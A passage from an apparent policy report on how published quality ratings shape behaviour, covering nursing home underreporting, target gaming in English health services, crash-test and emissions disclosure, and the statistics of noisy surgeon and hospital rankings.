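Homes left out 27% of falls among long-stay residents and 54% among short-stay residents, although only long-stay falls count towards the star rating. This difference is the strongest reason to doubt that homes omitted falls mainly to protect their stars. If a short-stay resident does not return from hospital, staff may never learn what the hospital found. Some short-stay residents may also have fallen at home just after leaving, because the inspector general counted anyone who entered hospital within a day of discharge. The long-stay figure is lower than the 40% that Sanghavi and Chen found for earlier years, but the methods differ too much for a firm comparison.

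### Missing drugs and added diagnoses

Some nursing homes use antipsychotic drugs to quieten residents with dementia, which can be dangerous, so CMS publishes the percentage of long-stay residents who receive them. It leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease, for whom it treats the drugs as appropriate. A home can therefore improve its score by giving the drugs to fewer residents or by recording one of these diagnoses for more of the residents who take them.

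Suppose a home has 100 long-stay residents, none with a condition that would exclude them from the measure, and gives antipsychotics to 20 of them. Its published rate should be 20%. If staff record schizophrenia for eight of the 20, those eight drop out of the calculation and the rate becomes 12 out of 92, or 13%. If staff also fail to record the drugs for two others, the rate falls to 10 out of 92, or 11%, even though 20 residents are still taking antipsychotics.

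Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, compared homes' assessments with Medicare claims for 238,778 residents in 2018 and 2019. Homes reported 87.8% of the antipsychotic use that appeared in the claims. Only 54.8% of the schizophrenia diagnoses in the assessments had a matching diagnosis in claims from the previous year. For 37% of residents whose antipsychotic use appeared in both sources, homes reported a diagnosis that qualified the use as appropriate. The claims did not support that diagnosis for nearly half of these residents.

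Some of the diagnoses without a supporting claim may be genuine. A resident diagnosed decades ago may not have had a recent claim for the condition, and records from private Medicare plans are incomplete. Some drug use is also missing from assessments simply because they cover only the previous seven days. Still, an unsupported diagnosis is harder to attribute to carelessness than an unreported fall, because someone has to add the diagnosis.

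### What managers say about coding

In interviews, nursing home administrators and staff have admitted that some of their strategies for raising ratings only changed coding and had no effect on residents. They also said that managers watched the ratings but often cared more about increasing revenue and avoiding lawsuits.

Davila, Shippee and colleagues (2019) interviewed 110 staff at 12 nursing homes, as well as 34 policy and industry leaders, for *Ins, Outs, and Unintended Consequences of the CMS Nursing Home Quality Measures*. The staff regarded the measures as important indicators of quality. But according to an account of the project by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, the homes' strategies included changes focused on data, and Shippee attributes much of the rise in star ratings to self-reported measures rather than to more staff or better inspections.

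Interviews can't show how much of the rise came from changes in coding. These changes can also make the figures more accurate, for example if staff had been recording bruises as major injuries.

### What independent records change

Staffing was the first area in which CMS stopped relying on homes' own summaries. Homes used to fill in a form covering about two weeks of staffing around the time of their inspection. They now submit payroll records every quarter, and CMS can audit these against what the home paid its staff.

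The switch from self-reported forms to payroll data is an imperfect test of whether nursing homes had reported honestly, because it also changed the period covered. If managers put extra nurses on duty when they expected inspectors, payroll figures for a whole quarter would be lower than those on the old forms, even if every form had been truthful. Either way, the payroll data would give families a better picture of normal staffing.

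Payroll records also show weekend staffing and staff turnover, which a two-week summary can't. CMS added both to the rating in July 2022, a change that *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite* credits to the new data. Because homes still submit the records themselves, CMS planned to give those that sent no data or wrong data the lowest possible turnover scores from April 2024.

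CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) reports that the national share of long-stay residents on antipsychotics is 14.64% under the old assessment-based measure and 16.98% under a new one that also uses claims. Not all of the increase is concealed drug use, because claims also include prescriptions outside the seven days that an assessment covers.

For falls the change is much larger. RTI International's *Long-Stay Nursing Home* (2025), a technical report written for CMS, adds claims in two steps:

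| Source of the fall figures | Average rate | Homes with no major falls |
|---|---|---|
| Homes' assessments only | 3.67% | 11.61% |
| Plus injuries in claims after a fall the home had reported | 4.17% | 8.72% |
| Plus falls found only in claims | 9.36% | 1.48% |

Most of the increase comes from falls that appear in claims but that homes had not recorded as causing a major injury. However, the new measure also counts more kinds of injury, including head injuries without loss of consciousness, so underreporting by homes does not explain the whole increase.

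A measure of falls based on better data can still be a poor measure of care. RTI International expected homes with more staff to have fewer falls under the new measure, and homes with more hospital admissions to have more falls. Both correlations were weak and in the opposite direction (0.15 for staffing and −0.08 for admissions). The measure does not adjust for residents' frailty, and homes that encourage residents to walk may have more falls than homes that keep them in bed.

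### The rating in 2026

CMS has fixed some parts of the system. Since January 2023 it has audited homes' schizophrenia diagnoses. A home that fails drops to one star for quality measures for six months, which lowers its overall rating by one star. The antipsychotic measure has included claims data since January 2026. CMS corrected the measure in April because it had wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia, according to *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User's Guide*, from AHCA/NCAL, the industry's main trade association.

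CMS changed how it calculates the inspection score in July 2025. Because of a backlog, the calculation included some inspections that were more than 45 months old. CMS dropped the oldest of the three inspections and weighted the latest at 75% and the one before it at 25%. Leaving complaints aside, a home with 120 penalty points at the oldest inspection, 60 at the next and 20 at the latest would have scored 50 under the old weights (one-sixth, one-third and one-half) and 30 under the new ones. CMS expected about a fifth of homes' inspection ratings to change.

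CMS also raises the rating thresholds for quality measures as scores rise. In July 2026 it increased them by half of the average improvement since January 2025, as AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User's Guide for July 2026 Refresh* explains. Plante Moran's *CMS updates five star QM rating thresholds in July 2026 refresh* (2026) warns that a home can lose stars as a result even if its performance has not declined. The increases slow star inflation, but the thresholds rise whether scores improved through better care or better coding. If coding alone raises the average score by 20 points, the thresholds rise by 10. Relative to the thresholds, a home that gained 20 points is then 10 points better off, and a home that changed nothing is 10 points worse off.

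On 25 February 2026 CMS removed the numbers of complaints and reported incidents from its website while it considered how to present them more clearly. This made it harder for the public to check homes' self-reported data independently. Complaints were one of the few sources that Han and colleagues could use for such checks. Faults that inspectors find when they investigate complaints still count towards the rating.

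The falls measure in the star rating was still self-reported in March 2026, according to LeadingAge Minnesota's *The Future of the Falls with Major Injury Quality Measure* (2026). Homes will soon have more reason to under-report falls, because Medicare payments are due to depend partly on the same measure. CMS has started a programme to audit the medical records behind the measures it uses for payment. It also accepted a recommendation from the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) to make the fall reports complete and accurate, but OIG lists this as unimplemented and expects an update in January 2027.

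## Quality that is not measured

Nursing homes can also raise their published scores honestly, by moving staff from unmeasured work to work that the scores cover. A nurse who spends more time preventing falls has less time for everything else. Residents may be better or worse off overall, and the published scores won't show which.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic model of this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain, among other things, why employers pay fixed wages even where they could measure output well and workers would respond strongly to incentive pay. One answer is that a strong reward for the measured part of a job draws effort away from the rest.

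### Dividing ten hours between two tasks

Suppose a manager has 10 hours to divide between a published task and an unpublished one, and the quality of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. The manager does best when a little more time would earn the same reward on either task. If quality is rewarded equally on both, that means five hours each. If publication triples the reward for quality on the published task, the manager does best by spending nine hours on it and one on the other, which makes its quality three times as high.

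| | Hours | Published quality | Unpublished quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Triple reward, same total hours | 9 and 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Triple reward, 13 hours in total | 11.7 and 1.3 | 3.42 | 1.14 | 4.56 |

If the manager works no extra hours, the published score rises by a third while total quality falls by a tenth. At 12.5 hours, total quality returns to its original level. The effect on overall quality therefore depends on whether publication increases effort or only shifts it to the published task. Even when the total recovers, the unpublished task can stay neglected, as it would not regain its original quality until the manager worked 50 hours.

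The example assumes that an hour spent on one task does nothing for the other, but in practice the same work can serve both. A nurse who turns a resident to prevent pressure ulcers may also notice an infection, so publishing pressure ulcer rates could improve infection care even if infection results are not published.

### Nursing home care that the website left out

The quality indicators that CMS introduced in 2002 covered only part of what nursing homes do. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores then improved on the reported measures and worsened on unreported ones. She found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality, so they seem to have shifted effort toward the reported measures.

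In a related working paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu used the months in 2002 when only the pilot states had the indicators. Inspectors everywhere were already checking about 190 aspects of each home. Lu took 5,434 homes inspected between January and September and compared those inspected before and after the pilot began in April, in pilot states and elsewhere.

After publication, inspectors in the pilot states found 1.2 more faults per visit than predicted by the trend elsewhere, against an average of about 5.6. The increase came from administration and residents' quality of life, which the indicators did not cover. Faults in unreported areas of clinical care barely changed. Lu argues that some clinical work shares staff time and skills with work on the reported measures, which offsets the competition between them, whereas other work only competes with it. Among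 the reported measures, the share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about a fifth, but three of the five she tested did not improve significantly.

For-profit and non-profit homes responded in much the same way. Among non-profit homes, however, each extra percentage point of revenue from donations was associated with about 0.39 more faults per inspection after publication. Homes without donations had about as many faults as before, or slightly fewer. Homes that seek donations may have the most reason to concentrate on published scores. The finding on donations is tentative because only 542 of the 1,035 non-profit homes reported any donation figures.

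The study relies on nine months of inspections and at most six pilot states. If inspectors in those states became stricter from April for some other reason, the result would look the same. The shift may also have been good for residents, because, as Lu notes, the reported measures could be the ones that matter most to their health. In the example above, if the published task matters three times as much as the other, the best split is to spend nine hours on it and one on the other.

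Hospital records provide a test that does not depend on inspectors. *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care* followed patients who went to a nursing home after a hospital stay between 1999 and 2005, with a comparison group of homes too small to have their results published. Two of the three published measures improved. The rate of avoidable returns to hospital within 30 days, which was not published, did not improve significantly and in some cases rose. Homes may have neglected whatever keeps patients out of hospital. But the published measures came from homes' own assessments and the readmissions from Medicare claims, so better paperwork could produce the same contrast without any shift in effort.

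Effort can also shift between times of year. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes respond to inspections by bringing in more and better-qualified staff, admitting fewer residents, temporarily discharging more, and improving care. The resulting ratings still helped predict which homes were better, but a resident's care in an ordinary week may be worse than what inspectors see.

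Lu calls the neglect of undisclosed quality "teaching to the test" in *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* (2023), which she gave to a US Senate committee. But she also said that disclosure had been effective in getting nursing homes to meet and exceed minimum standards.

### Waiting times and ambulance calls

Hospitals get no credit under a waiting-time target for treating anyone sooner than the limit. Under a 12-month limit, a patient who has waited 51 weeks for a minor operation matters more to the hospital's rating than someone in severe pain who joined the list last month. This may explain why Besley and colleagues found that some English patients at first waited until close to the limit.

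Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites a study in which the distribution of waiting times peaked at the four-hour mark. In surveys by the British Medical Association, doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during the measurement period. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry, so those ambulances could not answer other calls.

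Patients' accounts suggest that the improvement was real but smaller than reported. The share of surveyed patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96%.

The worst documented harm was at a major hospital's eye clinic, which met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, for which there was no target. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of these delays and cancellations, and the true number was probably higher. The same doctors saw both groups, so every appointment moved to a new patient was taken from someone already in treatment.

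A 1996 target required ambulance services to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services still managed only about 40%. Once the target counted towards their star ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%. However, an inspectorate found signs that staff in a third of services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. Their records showed a spike at eight minutes, probably because staff had relabelled responses of between eight and nine minutes. Crews racing to beat the limit might also have caused some of the bunching, so the spike can't show exactly how many recorded times were false.

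Even if the clocks had been accurate, the target would have affected who got help first. Some services classed under 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening and others over 50%, and some patients in urgent need had to wait behind less serious cases in the top category. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, "green" patients, who were not in immediate need and had no target, sometimes waited several hours. A national review later redesigned the system around patients' needs, including by stopping the clock only when the right vehicle arrived.

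These cases show that neglect happened, but not how common it was. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of gaming in the English health service, and most of their examples come from separate inquiries. Propper and colleagues looked at English hospitals as a whole and found little harm to other care. Another study, cited by Bevan and Hood, found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its critical care for adults. Patients could therefore learn nothing about critical care from the stars, though this does not mean the targets damaged it.

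### Power plants below the reporting threshold

Companies with several sites can move a problem from one site to another. From 2010, the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program required any facility that emitted more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year to report its emissions, and the EPA published them. The Department of Energy had long collected data on smaller power plants too, in a much less visible form, so researchers could follow plants on both sides of the threshold.

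Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, summarises a study he wrote with Lavender Yang and Pierre Jinghong Liang. Plants that had to report their emissions cut them by 7% per megawatt-hour relative to plants that did not. The cut was 10% at plants owned by listed companies and 14% at plants owned by S&P 500 companies, which suggests that pressure from shareholders played a part. But where a company owned both kinds of plant, emission rates rose by 25% to 60% at its smaller plants, which did not have to report. Muller attributes this rise to companies moving production to plants whose emissions were not disclosed.

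If the programme caused the increase in emission rates at small plants, they are a poor comparison group, and some of the headline 7% gap comes from small plants getting dirtier rather than large ones getting cleaner.

In tons, though, the leakage may have been modest. If a company has one plant that emits 1 million tons a year and another that emits 15,000, and both keep producing the same amount of electricity, a 7% cut at the first saves 70,000 tons and a 60% rise at the second adds 9,000. A plant below the threshold emits at most 25,000 tons, so a company would need many small plants to cancel out a substantial cut at a big one. Muller considers the leakage important and recommends that disclosure rules cover as many sites as possible.

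### The passenger's side of the car

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit organisation, began rating cars on a "small overlap" crash, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards.

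IIHS then crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings for the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have earned a good rating for the passenger's side, while three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one, the 2015 Toyota RAV4, poor. In the RAV4's passenger-side test, the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the car than in the driver-side test, and the door came open. Some differences between the sides were not due to neglect, because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals strengthen the driver's side of any car, and results vary a little from test to test. But two of the cars visibly had different structures on each side.

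A second test supports the idea that the ratings caused the imbalance. IIHS also put the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V through an older type of crash test, in which 40% of the car's width takes the impact, on the passenger's side. Both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries where people drive on the left run this older test on the right-hand side of the car, so manufacturers selling worldwide had to make both sides strong. They had no similar pressure from the small overlap test, which only IIHS ran.

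This does not mean that passengers became less safe. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly, and a car on the road always has a driver but may have no passenger. In the model's terms, manufacturers increased their total effort and put nearly all of the increase into the task whose results were published.

IIHS began to rate the passenger's side in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first group had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Small SUVs did worse the next spring, but they are a different kind of car, and manufacturers may have built the midsize models with better passenger-side structures all along. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reports that Ford had reinforced only the driver's side of the Escape for the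 2017 model year, and that the car got a poor rating on the passenger's side. The new rating exposed this gap, but these early results don't show how quickly manufacturers closed it.

### When unmeasured quality improves too

Managers are most likely to neglect unmeasured quality where they can easily separate it from what is measured. A carmaker can strengthen only one side of a car, and a clinic can tell new patients from returning ones. A nurse would find it harder to improve the measured part of a resident's clinical care without affecting the rest, which may be why Lu found no decline in the unmeasured part.

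Managers also spread their effort more widely when they don't know what the next report will cover. The eye clinic's managers knew which appointments counted, but employers who read OSHA's press releases about a fined neighbour could not predict which faults an inspector would find at their own workplace. This may help to explain why those employers also fixed kinds of fault that the press releases had not mentioned.

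The harm also depends on spare capacity. The clinic could see more new patients only by seeing fewer existing ones. English hospitals as a whole had rising budgets, which may be why the average harm was so small.

Publishing more measures reduces the scope for neglect, but the extra measures have to be good. Bevan and Hood conclude from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model that neither a few good measures nor a larger number of poor ones will prevent serious distortion. A cheaper safeguard is to occasionally test something outside the rating, as IIHS did with the seven SUVs. A manufacturer that expects such a test has less reason to strengthen only one side.

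## Chance and misclassification in published ratings

A surgeon can treat every patient well, report every death honestly and still get a bad rating through bad luck. Suppose a surgeon does 150 operations a year on patients who, after risk adjustment, have a 2% chance of dying in average hands. An average surgeon would then have three deaths a year in the long run, but not in every year. If the deaths are independent of each other, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* deaths in a year when the long-run average is λ:

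P(*k*) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

If the number of patient deaths per year for an average surgeon follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of three, the surgeon will have exactly three deaths in only 22% of years. In 8% of years the same surgeon will have six or more, and so will appear to be at least twice as dangerous as average.

A health department that wants to flag bad surgeons has to choose how many deaths count as suspicious. The last column of this table is for surgeons whose true death rate is double the average, so λ = 6 for one year and 18 for three.

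| Flag a surgeon at | Average surgeons wrongly flagged | Surgeons with double the death rate flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 6 deaths in one year | 8.4% (1 in 12) | 55% |
| 8 deaths in one year | 1.2% (1 in 84) | 26% |
| 16 deaths in three years | 2.2% (1 in 45) | 71% |

If the department flags surgeons at eight deaths a year, it misses about three-quarters of those whose patients die at twice the normal rate. About 15% of surgeons with this doubled rate will have three deaths or fewer that year and look no worse than average. Lowering the threshold to six catches more of them, but it also flags more average surgeons than dangerous ones, because most surgeons are average. If 95 surgeons in 100 are average and five have double the death rate, a threshold of six flags about eight average surgeons and three dangerous ones. A threshold of eight flags about one of each.

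Pooling three years of data helps. Three separate yearly checks that flag surgeons with eight or more deaths would flag 59% of those with double the average death rate at least once, and 3.5% of average surgeons. A single check that flags 16 or more deaths over the three years would catch more of the bad surgeons and flag fewer of the average ones, but by then a surgeon with double the death rate has had nine more deaths than an average one would. Pooling can also hide a recent decline. If a surgeon's death rate doubles this year after two normal years, the three-year total has only a 16% chance of reaching 16, whereas this year's deaths alone have a 26% chance of reaching eight.

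### Surgeons with too few operations

Many surgeons do far fewer than 150 operations of one kind a year. According to 2 Minute Medicine, when the English health service began to publish individual surgeons' death rates in 2013, Kate Walker and colleagues calculated how many surgeons did enough operations for the figures to reveal poor performance, defined as double the national death rate. London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) reports that, with three years of data, about three-quarters of heart and hip-fracture surgeons did enough operations, but only 17% of bowel cancer surgeons and 9% of those who remove part of the gullet or stomach. Five years of data raised the last two figures to about a third. Bowel cancer surgeons typically did about ten such operations a year, and would have needed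 to do ten times as many for even a 60% chance of detecting a poor performer.

Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, used surgeons' published figures. The typical colon cancer surgeon had done 55 operations over three years, and 3% of patients nationally died within 90 days. At that caseload, the figures had only about a 20% chance of exposing a surgeon with triple the national death rate. The exact chance depends on how many deaths it takes to flag a surgeon. With a threshold of six deaths, the Poisson distribution gives a chance of about 37%. For thyroid surgery, where 0.08% of patients die in hospital, a surgeon would probably not do enough operations in a career to reveal a death rate five times the average.

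In the official results, all but one of roughly 3,300 surgeons across six types of operation were rated acceptable. This could easily give patients false reassurance.

Harrison and colleagues recommend publishing rare outcomes by hospital and measuring surgeons on common ones. Suppose 20% of the patients in the example above have some complication, so that an average surgeon has 30 such patients a year. Flagging surgeons who reach 42 within a year would wrongly flag at most 1 in 45 average surgeons and catch about 99% of those with double the rate. Harrison and colleagues also suggest updating each surgeon's results after every operation instead of yearly. That shortens the delay, but more surgeons with acceptable results will be reviewed.

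### Margins of error around ranks

Rankings make these errors look larger, because a small difference in death rates can move a surgeon many places. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, reanalysed results for 17 of the 87 surgeons named in New York's report for 1990–92. The state's average death rate was 2.99%. These are three of the 17:

| Operations | Deaths | Risk-adjusted death rate | 95% interval |
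|---|---|---|---|
| 257 | 6 | 2.79% | 1.02–6.07% |
| 636 | 33 | 5.14% | 3.56–7.22% |
| 222 | 13 | 5.45% | 2.90–9.32% |

The surgeon in the last row had the highest rate of the 17, but the state could not call it significantly worse than average because its interval includes the average, 2.99%. The state could call the second-row surgeon's slightly lower rate significantly worse than average because that surgeon performed many more operations.

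Goldstein and Spiegelhalter estimated intervals for the surgeons' ranks by simulating thousands of sets of death rates that fitted the data and ranking the surgeons in each set. They could confidently place only five of the 17 surgeons in the upper or lower half. Green and Wintfeld had earlier noticed that 46% of New York's surgeons switched halves of the list in one year, and took this as a sign of poor risk adjustment. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter replied that such movement is inevitable when ranking people with similar performance, and that 50% would switch halves if the order were completely random.

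Jha and Epstein found that the ratings still predicted patients' chances of survival. But luck can determine one surgeon's rank, even though it largely averages out over a whole group of surgeons.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter found the same problem in schools. Two schools can differ significantly even if their 95% intervals overlap, though readers often assume otherwise. If both averages have the same standard error *s*, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.41*s*, so a gap of 1.96 × 1.41*s*, or 2.8*s*, is significant. Intervals of 1.4*s* on either side of each average just touch at that gap. Even with these narrower intervals, and after adjusting for pupils' earlier GCSE results, about two-thirds of the comparisons between 325 schools and colleges showed no clear difference at A level. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter would use such rankings only to pick out extreme cases for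 a closer look.

### Choosing a school from old results

Parents also want to know how a school will do in the future. A family choosing a secondary school in 2008 could see exam results from 2007, but their child would not sit the exams until 2014. In *The Limitations of Using School League Tables to Inform School Choice*, Leckie and Goldstein (2009) estimated how much each of 266 English schools added to pupils' results, given the pupils' earlier attainment and background, and then predicted each school's contribution for 2014.

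| Statistically clear differences | Pupils taking exams in 2007 | Pupils taking exams in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools that differ from the average | 63.2% | 3.4% |
| Pairs of schools that differ from each other | 62.7% | 2.1% |

The differences almost disappear because schools change. The correlation between schools' effects in 2002 and 2007 was 0.64. Leckie and Goldstein had no data for a seven-year gap, so they used this five-year figure, which probably makes the predictions look better than they are. *School League Tables*, from the University of Bristol, reports that many schools in the top quarter in 2002 were below average seven years later.

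League tables are more useful for choosing a school than Leckie and Goldstein suggest when they conclude that the tables have "very little to offer as guides to school choice". Parents have to choose a school and do not need 95% confidence to do it. If schools' effects are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.64 over time, the better of two randomly chosen schools has about a 72% chance of still being better later. The chance is closer to 50% for two schools with similar results, and a family may have only such schools nearby.

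The age of the results matters much less for accountability, which concerns how a school is doing now. Noise is therefore a bigger obstacle to the selection pathway in schools than to the reputation pathway, which is also the one the Welsh evidence supports.

### Why the worst-rated seem to improve

Suppose 100 surgeons each have three expected patient deaths a year. In a typical year, about eight of them will have six or more deaths, with an average of 6.6. The next year, the same eight will average three. Their death rate falls by 55% through regression to the mean alone, but a department that published their names in between could easily attribute the fall to publication.

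Real surgeons do differ, so some of those at the bottom belong there and will improve by less. A technique called shrinkage estimates how much of a bad result is likely to last. It replaces a surgeon's own death rate with a compromise between that rate and the average. If true death rates vary around 2% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the correct weight on a surgeon's own record is

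expected deaths ÷ (expected deaths + 4),

where 4 is the square of the average divided by the variance (2² ÷ 1²). With one year of data the weight is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. A surgeon with eight deaths in 150 operations has a raw rate of 5.3%, but the best estimate of the true rate is 2% + 0.43 × 3.3%, or 3.4%. That means about five deaths next year, so one should expect a fall of more than a third without any improvement in care. If the surgeon kept up the same raw rate for three years, the weight would rise to 69% and the estimate to 4.3%.

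Shrinkage makes extreme ratings less likely for surgeons with few operations, but it also makes the dangerous ones among them look closer to average. When Goldstein and Spiegelhalter applied it to the 17 New York surgeons, the number who differed significantly from the state average fell from three to one.

Timing can also help distinguish regression to the mean from an effect of publication. Death rates are usually published a year or more after the period they cover. If the lowest-rated surgeons had already improved before anyone saw the report, publication cannot have caused that improvement.

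### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows the margin of error without ranking providers. Each provider is a dot, with its number of operations on the horizontal axis and its death rate on the vertical axis. Curved lines mark how far from the average a provider could plausibly be by chance. The lines are far apart on the left, where providers have few operations, and close together on the right. In the surgeon example, the upper 95% limit is eight deaths in 150 operations (5.3%), 16 in 450 (3.6%) and 42 in 1,500 (2.8%). A death rate of 4% would therefore be below the upper limit for a surgeon with 150 operations but well above it for a hospital with 1,500.

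A funnel plot's control limits are very narrow for a very large hospital, because chance has almost no effect on its results. A slight difference in patients that the risk adjustment missed could therefore push the hospital outside the limits. The statistician David Spiegelhalter developed a version whose limits stop narrowing at high volumes to address this, according to *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the REF, Britain's assessment of university research.

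Funnel plots can still mislead when they include many organisations. NHS England uses them to judge which hospital trusts' scores have really changed from one quarter to the next. *NHS Oversight Framework* lists 17 trusts outside the 95% limits in the second quarter of 2025/26. England has about 200 trusts, so if the limits work as intended, about ten should fall outside them by chance. Four trusts were also outside the stricter 99.8% limits. Chance would rarely put even one trust there, so those four changes were probably real. Many of the other 13 may have been due to chance, although the document gives a reason for each.

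### Cut-offs and weights

Grades hide the margin of error and create sharp differences between similar organisations. In one quarter, 38 trusts moved between the four segments of the new English hospital tables. Six moved because of a rule about financial deficits, and eight had a significant change in their average score. The other 24 moved without a significant change, while nine trusts had one and stayed in the same segment. A move between segments was therefore a poor sign that a trust's performance had changed.

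Until this year, each segment was a quarter of the ranking. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* instead sets fixed limits on the average score, which runs from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Segment 2, for example, covers scores from 1.94 to 2.33. NHS England acknowledges in the manual that the bottom of one segment is unlikely to differ significantly from the top of the next.

Cut-offs within the measures cause further jumps. On some measures, a trust that meets the target scores 1, while the best of those that miss it scores 2. Suppose a trust averages 2.36 across 20 equally weighted measures, and on one of them it reaches 79.9% against a target of 80%, the best result among the trusts that missed. If it treats a few more patients in time, its score on that measure changes from 2 to 1, its average falls to 2.31, and it moves from segment 3 to segment 2. NHS Providers, which represents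 the trusts, also objects that a trust can appear to improve only because others got worse. The fixed limits do not fully solve this, because many of the individual scores still depend on how a trust compares with others.

The deficit rule shows how much weights matter. A trust in deficit cannot rise above segment 3, however well it treats patients, and NHS England counted 108 trusts in deficit at the end of 2025/26. In an example from NHS England's guide to the tables, one trust could rank anywhere from 3rd to 90th. Its average score could be between 1.4 and 2.6, a range that covers three of the four segments under the new limits. The interval is wide because the trust did very well on some measures and badly on others, so its rank depends heavily on which measures count.

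Even raters who agree on what to measure can reach opposite results. Massachusetts officials gave four companies the same data on 2.5 million hospital stays and asked them to calculate each hospital's overall risk-adjusted death rate. Shahian, Wolf and Iezzoni (2010) report in *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* that of the 28 hospitals with higher mortality than expected in 2006 under one method, 12 had lower mortality than expected under at least one of the others. Part of the reason is that the companies left out different patients. According to NEJM Clinician, the methods covered between 28% and 95% of hospital stays.

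Four national American ratings agreed even less. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Which hospitals are best or worst?* describes a comparison of ratings from *U.S. News & World Report*, *Consumer Reports*, Healthgrades and the Leapfrog Group. Of the 844 hospitals rated as high performers by at least one of them, only 10% were high performers in a second rating, and none were in all four. According to the American Hospital Association (2015), the researchers attributed this mostly to differences in what the ratings measured. A hospital can be safe without being the best place to treat a rare cancer, so the ratings could all be right, but a patient who sees only the word "best" cannot tell what was measured.

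### What noise does to incentives

Chance weakens the reward for improving. Suppose a surgeon with double the average death rate improves to the average, which saves three lives a year. If eight deaths in a year bring a bad rating, the surgeon's yearly chance of getting one falls from 26% to 1%, but they would have avoided a bad rating in about three years out of four without improving. With three years of data, the chance falls from 71% to 2%, but the surgeon has to wait three years for the full benefit. An average surgeon who halves their death rate gains almost nothing under either system, because they were already unlikely to get a bad rating.

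Health Data Management's *Hospital Ratings Data, Methodologies Need to Be Open* reports that the researchers thought the four conflicting American ratings gave hospitals little guidance on where to focus their efforts. A hospital can also advertise its most favorable rating and ignore the rest.

Noise also gives people with bad ratings a plausible reason to dismiss them. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter cite a newspaper interview in which the surgeon ranked 87th out of 87 in New York's 1993 tables advised whoever came last next time to stay calm. This may be good advice, but surgeons who deserve their rating can follow it too. In the example where five in every 100 surgeons are bad and a surgeon is flagged at eight deaths, a flagged surgeon who blames bad luck will be right slightly less than half the time.

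## Conditions under which disclosure works

Publishing safety records in company accounts seems to have made American mines safer, while years of published death rates hardly changed where heart patients went for surgery. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared 18 disclosure policies, 15 American and three international, to find out why some succeed and others fail. They call these policies targeted transparency, meaning that a government requires companies or agencies to publish standardised, comparable facts for a specific purpose, such as reducing injuries. Freedom-of-information laws, by contrast, open up official records in general.

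*The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) examines eight American policies in depth, drawing on earlier studies of each. It rates a policy as highly effective if most users and disclosers changed their behaviour as intended, moderately effective if a substantial share did but with gaps or side effects, and ineffective if few did or the changes ran counter to the policy's aims.

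### The action cycle

The book's explanation is a cycle of action and reaction between those who read the information and those who publish it. Nutrition labels, which Congress made compulsory on packaged food to reduce heart disease and cancer, show how it should work:

1. Companies print the amounts of fat and other nutrients on the packet.
2. Shoppers notice the figures, understand them and buy different food.
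3. Companies notice the change in sales and work out the reason for it.
4. Companies change their products in a way that serves the law's purpose.

Nutrition labels only partly improved what shoppers understood, what they bought and what companies sold. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) reports that many shoppers did not understand terms such as "saturated fat", and that some dieters chose low-fat products that were high in calories. Most companies kept selling their usual products and added low-fat versions.

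The cycle works only if the information becomes "embedded" in the routine decisions of both users and managers. Users must think it worth having, get it when and where they make decisions, and understand it. Managers must care how users react, be able to detect the reaction, and interpret it correctly. A carmaker that takes three or four years to design a model cannot respond quickly to a bad safety rating, even if it wants to.

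These are the book's ratings of the eight policies:

| Policy | Embedded in users' decisions | Embedded in disclosers' decisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | High | High | Highly effective |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | High | High | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending by race and area | Moderate to high | Low day to day, high around mergers | Highly effective |
| Nutrition labels | High for some, low for others | Moderate | Moderately effective |
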